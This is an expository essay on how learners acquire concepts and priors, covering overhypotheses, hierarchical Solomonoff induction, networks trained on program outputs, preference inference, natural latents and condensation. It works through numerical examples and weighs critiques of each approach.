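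Background knowledge y can lead a learner to favour a false hypothesis by shortening its description more than that of the true one. If y leaves the true hypothesis at 20 bits and shortens a rival from 25 bits to 5, a learner that favoured the true hypothesis by 5 bits now favours the rival by 15. Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest that background knowledge should never slow convergence, because K(ν|y) is never larger than K(ν), but predictions depend on the hypotheses' relative lengths, which y can change in either direction.

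### Bags of marbles

The words a learner already knows can inform guesses about a new word with a different meaning, if the learner expects words to have something in common. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds only black marbles in some and only white ones in others. A single black marble from a new bag then suggests that all the marbles in that bag are black. Goodman called a generalisation like "every bag is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis.

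Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could acquire one. Their model has several levels:

- The marbles that someone draws from a bag depend on the proportion of black marbles in that bag.
- The proportions in different bags depend on two numbers that describe the whole stack. β is the average proportion of black marbles. α is small if each bag is nearly uniform and large if all the bags have roughly the same mixture.
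- α and β have priors of their own. All values of β are equally likely, while α has the probability density e^(−α), which has a mean of 1.

If k of the first n marbles from a bag are black, the probability that the next one is black is (k + αβ)/(n + α). When β is one half, this is Carnap's rule for predicting the next bit, with α in place of his λ. Carnap let reasonable people differ over λ, but here the learner can estimate it from other bags:

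| α (with β = ½) | Chance that the next marble is black, after one black marble | Chance that 20 marbles from one bag are all black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 42% |
| 14 | 53% | 0.04% |

Twenty black marbles from one bag are about 1,000 times as probable if α is 0.1 as if it is 14, so one such bag gives about 10 bits of evidence for the smaller value. Kemp and colleagues gave their model ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones. After one black marble was drawn from a new bag, the model inferred that almost all the marbles in that bag were black. In a simpler model with fixed values of α and β, the first 20 bags had no effect on predictions about the new one.

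People also seem to use overhypotheses. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe was brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. The model behaves similarly after it is given data on 20 tribes. Each tribe has a single skin colour, but obesity rates range from 10% to 40% across tribes. The average rate is 25%, and an α of 14 matches the spread, so one obese person raises the estimate for a new tribe only to 30%.

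In word learning, categories correspond to the bags, and the shape of an object corresponds to the colour of a marble. The shape bias is the expectation that objects with the same name have the same shape, even if they differ in colour or texture. Linda Smith and colleagues reported in 2002 that laboratory training can produce this bias in children earlier than it normally appears. Kemp and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that children learn the bias.

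The model suggests why a little training might be enough. Suppose a child learns four invented words from two objects each, and objects with the same name match in shape but not in colour. If there are ten equally common shapes, two objects in a category have the same shape with probability 92% when α is 0.1 and 16% when α is 14. Four matching pairs then give 10 bits of evidence that categories are uniform in shape. With ten equally common colours, the four mismatches give 13 bits of evidence that they are not uniform in colour.

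### New primitives from repeated fragments

The marble model can learn that shape matters more than colour, but only because its designers gave it both features. Library learning can extend the description language itself. DreamCoder, a well-known example by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, alternates between searching for programs that solve a set of tasks and adding recurring fragments of those programs to its language as new primitives.

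Suppose that a language for bead concepts has six symbols: "red", "spotted", "large", "and", "or" and "not". If they are equally probable, each costs log 6, or 2.58 bits. Writing each connective before the things it connects makes brackets unnecessary, so "red or spotted, but not both" takes eight symbols:

and or red spotted not and red spotted

A learner that has met several concepts of this form could add "exclusive or" as a seventh symbol. Every symbol then costs log 7, or 2.81 bits, but some concepts become much shorter:

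| Concept | Six symbols | With "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 symbol, 2.6 bits | 1 symbol, 2.8 bits |
| red or spotted, but not both | 8 symbols, 20.7 bits | 3 symbols, 8.4 bits |
| an odd number of the three features | 22 symbols, 56.9 bits | 5 symbols, 14.0 bits |

The head start of "red" over "odd number" falls from 54 bits to 11. If each example gives 0.5 bits of evidence for "odd number", the learner reaches even odds after about 109 examples in the first language and about 22 in the second.

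The learner also has to store the definition of "exclusive or", which takes about 21 bits. Each use of the new primitive saves about 12 bits, so two uses save more than the definition takes, provided that the learner's other programs are short enough for the small increase in bits per symbol not to matter. But the learner must find its first programs without the new primitive. If "odd number" is the only task it ever meets, it has to find all 22 symbols by search, whereas it would have got the fragment from a few easier tasks.

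### A prior over machines

Adding a primitive to a universal language changes the reference machine, so library learning amounts to revising the machine in the light of data. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, does this for all universal machines at once. An ordinary Solomonoff learner predicts a single string, but experience often consists of many separate strings in no particular order. Joining them into one long y can add information that the strings do not contain, for example if someone has sorted them. Young instead gives each universal machine U_i a weight H(U_i) and averages their priors:

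P_H(x) = Σ H(U_i) M_{U_i}(x)

After each string, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so machines that make the earlier strings simple gain on the others.

The machines U and V from the earlier example show how this works. V is the gruesome machine with a one-bit program for ten zeros followed by ones. Suppose that a learner gives U and V equal weight, and that each string records eleven emeralds from a different mine, all of them green. V's prior gives eleven zeros half the probability that U's does, so each mine halves V's weight relative to U's. The learner then sees ten green emeralds from a new mine:

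| Earlier mines | Probability that the eleventh emerald is blue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

A learner that started again with V at every mine would put the probability at 99.9% each time. After nine mines, the averaging learner has only reached even odds, because the ten green emeralds from the new mine favour V by 512 to 1.

Averaging in this way still amounts to choosing a machine when there is only one string. Young proves that averaging Solomonoff priors, with some weight on every universal machine, gives the Solomonoff prior of a single universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is such an average. For instance, the even mixture of U and V gives weight 1/4 to the grue-like pattern and 3/4 to U's prior, and assigning code words as before produces a single machine with those weights.

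Young acknowledges that the method depends on the weights H just as an ordinary Solomonoff learner depends on its machine. If H had favoured V by 1,024 to 1, the learner would have needed 19 mines instead of nine to reach even odds. But the method lets separate strings count as evidence about the machine. Young also proves a regret bound for sets of strings, so the average excess loss per string shrinks towards zero as the set grows.

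### Training networks on the outputs of programs

No program can compute Young's average, but a neural network can learn a rough substitute for a Solomonoff prior from samples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a variant of Brainfuck, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Its weights were then fixed, so the training data determined its prior, and it could adapt to a new sequence only through the symbols it had already read.

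Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other data. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, gained most on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small.

Grau-Moya and colleagues still had to choose a language and a distribution of programs. Sampling programs unevenly gave them 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that uneven sampling of this kind still yields the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, much as Sterkenburg had shown for biased coins. They also note that their machines may give little probability to tasks people care about, whereas text written by people is close to those tasks.

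Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, made training data by passing random characters through networks with random weights. A transformer trained on this data predicted six simple datasets better than chance before it had seen any of them. Further training on real data, including language and code, converged faster and generalised better than training without the earlier stage. Bloem's example of a pattern that could transfer is that a character common at the start of a string is likely to be common at the end. The character varies from string to string, so the pattern is an overhypothesis like the one about bags of marbles.

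But training on one machine's outputs may not help much with another's. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study networks whose average loss on the training distribution is within η bits of the best possible. The approximation adds at most 0.7η to the total squared error, averaged over environments in their training proportions. In a single environment with prior weight w, however, it can add an amount proportional to η/w. Guessing at random after a very rare opening adds little to a network's average training loss. If an opening has probability 2^−20 and η is 0.01, the network could guess at random for the next 10,485 symbols and still be within η bits of the best possible loss.

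When environments occur in the proportions a different machine would give them, Li and Teng bound the added error by a multiple of c + 4^c η, where c is the translation constant. For U and V, c is 24 and 4^c is about 280 trillion, so the bound guarantees almost nothing unless training is nearly perfect. Adding the neglected environments to the training data is more practical. If they make up 1% of the data, the bound contains 100η, however rare they were before.

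It is also unclear whether good prediction shows that a network has learned anything like a Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction does not show this, because any sufficiently general predictor exploits statistical regularities, whether or not it weights programs by their length.

### The prior at the top

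All these methods still need a prior at the highest level, whether over α, over machines or over the programs that generate training data. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge the threat of an infinite regress. They would add levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

A defender of hierarchical learning can add that the top level has more evidence than any single concept does, because every task provides evidence about it. In the example of the tribes, the prior density of α is about 442,000 times as high at 1 as at 14, which favors 1 by 19 bits. With β at 25%, the obesity figures for 20 tribes favor α = 14 over α = 1 by 30 bits, so about 13 tribes would be enough to offset the prior. The learner can therefore have a well-supported value of α before it observes anyone from a new tribe.

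Kemp and colleagues report that the mean of the prior on α has relatively little effect on their model's qualitative predictions. An extreme prior would still matter. If the mean were 0.1 instead of 1, the head start would be 188 bits, and it would take about 125 tribes to cancel it.

More tasks help only if the overhypotheses make different predictions about them. "Every bag is uniform in colour" has a grue-like rival, "every bag opened before time t is uniform in colour, and every other bag is mixed". Both fit all the bags opened before t, so opening more bags before then cannot help to choose between them.

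## Can learners with different machines arrive at the same concepts?

Learners with different machines and priors might still arrive at the same concepts because they live in the same world. The theorems on merging partly support this, since they show that the predictions of Solomonoff learners converge as data accumulate. But two learners can agree about what they will observe and still use different concepts to predict it.

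Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a coin. Alice believes the coin has a fixed bias, and at first she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob has no notion of bias. He imagines an urn that starts with one black marble and one white one. Each flip is a draw from the urn, with black for heads, and the marble then goes back with another of the same colour. After k heads in n flips, both give heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, which is Carnap's rule with λ = 2. They also assign the same probability to every longer sequence, so no series of flips could favour one view over the other. Yet they use different hidden, or latent, variables, since Alice's bias stays fixed while the contents of Bob's urn change with every flip.

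### Preferences and planning

Simplicity does not always choose between such accounts either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows everything a person would do and wants to infer what the person prefers. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. In their model, a reward function R scores what happens, and a planner p turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) is the behaviour that the observer sees. At least three odd pairs always fit:

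- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that ignores rewards and always does what the person does, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that earns as little reward as it can, with a reward of −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else

Each of the three odd pairs is more complex than the simplest pair that fits by at most a constant, which depends on the machine. Running p on R produces the behaviour, so a few extra instructions turn a program for any fitting pair into a program for the behaviour. A few more turn that program into one for any of the three odd pairs.

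A constant difference in complexity could still allow a sensible pair to be the simplest on a suitable machine. Armstrong and Mindermann think it probably would not be, because a realistic account of someone's preferences and biases contains information that the behaviour alone does not. They conclude that an observer needs further assumptions, such as which actions count as mistakes. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and mostly agree, but they didn't get them from behaviour and simplicity alone.

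### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful that learners' concepts will generally match. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world can be summarized compactly in ways useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use these summaries. Unlike Lewis's claim that some properties are objectively natural, the hypothesis predicts what learners will do, so observing them could prove it wrong.

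*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites everyday evidence for convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings must happen before they hear the word. That seems right, but babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the world.

Their theorem concerns a narrower question. When can Alice be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one Bob uses? The two learners observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and give every combination of values the same probability. Each learner's latent Λ must also explain everything that connects the two observations, a condition called mediation:

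P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

So once a learner knows Λ, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. The other condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone reveal the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature nearly meets both for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either portion gives almost exactly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one portion are almost independent of those in the other. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent.

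The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. A natural latent is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes the value of Alice's. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so once its value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are the values of Alice's latent that she reads from each. Those two values always match, and independent quantities can always match only if neither of them varies.

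For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same distinctions.

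All of this assumes that the learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide what they see into the same two parts. The theorem therefore does not cover one learner using U and another using V after ten green emeralds, since they disagree about the next one. It applies only once more data have made their predictions agree.

### Long batches and short ones

Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures each failure in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one observation, and the mediation error is the information that the observations still share once Bob's latent is known. For two observations, Bob's latent then leaves at most

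mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining, mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

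The same formula gives much worse results for short batches:

| Flips in each batch | Chance that the same side wins both | Redundancy error for the winner of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 0.77 bits |
| 101 | 94% | 0.18 bits |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.058 bits |

For batches of three, the bound on the remaining uncertainty is 1.54 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound guarantees nothing.

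The winning side is redundant in long batches but does not mediate between them, since a side that wins one batch by a wide margin will probably win the next by a wide margin too. The bias that Alice tracks comes closer to being a natural latent. No finite batch reveals it exactly, so suppose she only wants to know which of ten equal bands it falls in. Specifying the band takes 3.3 bits, and after a batch of 1,000 flips, about 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain.

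Bob can now translate Alice's concept into his own terms. The marbles in his urn after the first batch mediate between the two batches, because his predictions for the second batch depend only on the urn's contents. The marbles also leave only 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Alice's band. If the first batch has only three flips, about 2.7 of the 3.3 bits of uncertainty remain. Alice and Bob still make exactly the same predictions, but an urn of five marbles contains almost nothing that corresponds to "the bias is between 0.6 and 0.7".

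Given only the band that the bias falls in, two batches of 1,000 flips still share about 1 bit of information, because both indicate where in the band the bias lies. Narrower bands would reduce this mediation error but increase the redundancy error, because one batch would determine the band less often. A coin's bias is therefore a natural latent only to a certain precision, which improves as the batches grow.

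How the learners group their observations also matters. If Alice treated the 2,000 flips as 2,000 separate observations, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping small observations into large ones, but a learner with only three flips has too few to do this.

### Where the machine comes back in

Wentworth and Lorell's post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) restates the theory in terms of programs instead of probabilities. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender brings another glass of the same kind, though the two have never agreed on what the kind includes. Both are Solomonoff learners, and the puzzle is how they could settle on the same category after so little communication.

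The data are now particular strings x₁, …, xₙ, one for each drink. A latent is itself a string, which a learner combines with a separate remainder for each drink. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the remainders together are about as short as any description of this form for the whole collection.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink taken alone, Λ′ and that drink's remainder are about as short as the shortest program for that drink.

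If Λ mediates to within ε bits and Λ′ is redundant to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is the whole collection. The right-hand side is a fixed multiple of the sum, plus a constant. So a short program can compute the redundant string from the mediating one, and two strings that each meet both conditions can be computed from each other by short programs.

For example, suppose three strings each start with the same 10,000 random bits, followed by 10,000 random bits of their own. The shared bits form a natural latent because every string contains all of them and the remaining bits of each string are unrelated to those of the others.

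The result assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same machine. If they don't, the bits needed to simulate one machine on the other count towards the errors ε and ε′. For U and V, that is at most 24 bits, which is negligible compared with 10,000 shared bits. Even the 829 bits of Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter might be tolerable. But for the eight-bit strings that represented bead concepts, either the logarithm or the constant could exceed the information the strings share.

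So the amount of information in each example matters, as well as the number of examples. A photograph of a dalmatian can contain millions of bits, which makes it more like a long batch of flips than a single flip, and two photographs might be enough for different learners to find nearly the same shared content. This is probably the most encouraging part of the theory for a learner with few examples. But rich examples don't help with distinctions that take only a few bits to specify, and many disagreements about what a word covers are that small.

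It also does not settle whether learners will agree about the next case. Learners using U and V can agree on everything that ten green emeralds have in common and still disagree about whether the eleventh will share it. The post avoids this problem by assuming that the bartender makes the new drink by the same process that both learners already believe produced the old ones.

To handle several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender try to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has a natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a division exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must belong to the same group. But all drinks are liquids in containers, so this rule, taken literally, puts every drink in one group. The post proposes setting aside what both learners already know about drinks in general, which requires each to know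 what the other knows.

Nested categories are harder still. Two dalmatians share more with each other than with a terrier, but all three share something, so they must go in the same group. That group has no natural latent, because a terrier reveals nothing about what only dalmatians have in common. If the learners first set aside everything they know about dogs, "dalmatian" can emerge as its own group, but they must already have agreed on "dog".

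### Condensation

Condensation, a theory by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, deals directly with nested concepts. Abram Demski explains in his review *Condensation* (2025) that the aim is to encode data so that particular questions are easy to answer. In ordinary information theory, the aim is instead to find the shortest encoding of all the data, which can be unreadable.

Demski imagines an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The shorter the total length of those notebooks, the better.

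Suppose that visitors ask for descriptions of two dalmatians and a terrier. Each description takes 150 bits, of which 100 apply to dogs in general. The dalmatians share another 40 bits, which leaves 10 bits for each dalmatian and 50 for the terrier. (These lengths are invented.) Here are the costs for three ways of organising the notebooks:

| The visitor asks about | One notebook for everything | A full notebook for each dog | Shared notebooks for "dog" and "dalmatian" |
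|---|---|---|---|
| one dalmatian | 210 bits | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| both dalmatians | 210 bits | 300 bits | 160 bits |
| one dalmatian and the terrier | 210 bits | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| all three dogs | 210 bits | 450 bits | 210 bits |

The last column has the lowest possible value in every row, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. For compression alone, only the last row matters, and the single notebook does just as well there. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the last column's advantage in the other rows local relevance, because a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

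Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same material correspond if we compare each notebook together with the more general ones the clerk fetches with it. If one library stores the fact that dalmatians have four legs under "dog", another could not store it only under "dalmatian" without wasting space when someone also asks about the terrier. One library can still word its "dalmatian" notebook so that it makes sense only to someone who has already read "dog", but the two notebooks together contain the same information in both libraries. A more general result, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, covers imperfect condensations. Some of the information in one library's notebook may then be in neighbouring notebooks of the other, so the comparison has to include a few more of them.

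Natural latents are a special case of condensation in which one notebook has every tag and each observation has its own notebook. Condensation can describe several levels at once, so learners can agree on both "dalmatian" and "dog". But in a perfect condensation, every example must reveal the general notebooks above it, so one dalmatian must be enough to work out everything in "dog" and "dalmatian".

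This requirement is again strong when each example carries little information. Demski gives the bias of a coin as an example of a general latent, with the individual flips as the questions. If the bias is stored in ten bands, answering a question about one flip requires retrieving 3.3 bits for the band and about 0.7 bits for the flip, although the answer contains only 1 bit. If the questions are about long batches of flips, retrieving the band adds little waste because the batches largely reveal it anyway.

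Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation. Suppose that half of all beads are red and half are spotted, independently, and there are three questions. Is the bead red? Is it spotted? Is it exactly one of the two? Any two answers are independent, so if the notebooks contain no wasted bits for any pair of questions, they can share nothing, and each must hold 1 bit. All three together then take up 3 bits, but 2 bits would be enough because any two answers determine the third.

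Condensation still depends on the learner's starting point, because someone has to supply the questions. Demski suggests thinking of these as whatever interests us, or as variables we already believe in. Two learners with different interests could therefore build different perfect libraries. To arrive at the same concepts, they also need to agree on how probable the different answers are. Eisenstat thought that Wentworth's theory made concepts too objective, and preferred to look for what different learners have in common. Even so, his mathematics gives a unique set of concepts, up to translation, whenever the given questions have a perfect condensation.

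Demski also doubts parts of this account. It ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and the rules about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify except by the theorems they lead to. If visitors only ever asked one question, a full notebook for each dog would also be perfect, and the concept "dog" would be useless.

### Sensors, goals and the choice of variables

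Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), argues that learners who share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are similar to each other. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". An islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula would not acquire the concept "Bulgaria" from any number of history lectures. If all such cases are exempt from the natural abstraction hypothesis, he argues, it comes close to the claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

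His most careful example holds the world and the senses fixed. Two players see the same grid of 36 black and white pixels, can flip one pixel at a time, and must keep their programs short. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black middle. The first player will probably develop concepts for the top and bottom halves, and the second for the rim and the middle.

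In a reply in the comments, Wentworth accepts that learners need to deal with much the same environment, but not that they need the same senses or goals. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. A learner with narrow aims may use only some of the natural abstractions, but one that can pursue many different aims will need nearly all of them, or be able to learn them when necessary. It could in principle do without them by simulating every detail, but only with an enormous amount of computation. He adds that if capable general-purpose learners with different goals did not converge, that would be the sort of evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

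This makes the hypothesis testable, but it also places the agreement late in learning, when a learner is already very capable. The pixel game shows another limit. If the starting colours are random and independent, no pixel carries information about any other, so the grid has no natural latent except a trivial one that never varies, yet the players' concepts are still useful. Natural latents can explain why learners share some concepts, but learners with a definite goal also need concepts they would never have formed from prediction alone.

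Other critics have objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are thermometer readings from two parts of a gas, each equal to the temperature plus a small independent error of the same kind. Each reading alone reveals the temperature fairly well. The same readings can also be described by their average and their difference. The difference reveals nothing about the temperature, so the temperature is no longer redundant over the new pair, although no information has been lost.

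Wentworth argues that physics favours some ways of dividing up the world, because things mostly affect what is near them and a learner's senses don't normally blend the states of several distant places into one signal. How a learner encodes the state of any one place doesn't affect redundancy, which depends only on the information available there. Critics reply that it is reasonable to describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, as physicists often do, even though this description mixes distant things.

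Locality breaks some ties that logic could not. Almost any small patch of a bead's surface shows whether the bead is red, so "red" is redundant across patches. No patch shows how large the bead is, so none can show whether it has an odd number of the three features, and "odd number" is therefore not redundant. But "large" isn't redundant either, though most people would call it a fairly natural concept.

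Locality gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Anyone who knows when an emerald was first examined can work out whether it is grue from whether it is green, and vice versa. Under the translation theorem, two latents are equivalent if each is a function of the other, so green and grue are equivalent once the date of first examination is among the shared background facts.

### Comparing trained networks

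One way to check for convergence is to compare trained neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that networks with different designs and training data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues tested a stronger form of this idea on text embeddings, the lists of numbers in which language networks encode passages. They learned to translate one network's embeddings into another's without any matching pairs. The translated embeddings were often close to those the second network produced for the same text.

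Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that some common measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size, even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of representations disappeared. But different networks still tended to place the same items close together, even when one had learned from images and the other from text.

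That is closer to a shared sense of similarity than to a shared set of concepts. It also has a more ordinary explanation than natural abstractions. The networks learned from photographs and text made by people, so human senses and interests had already filtered the material.
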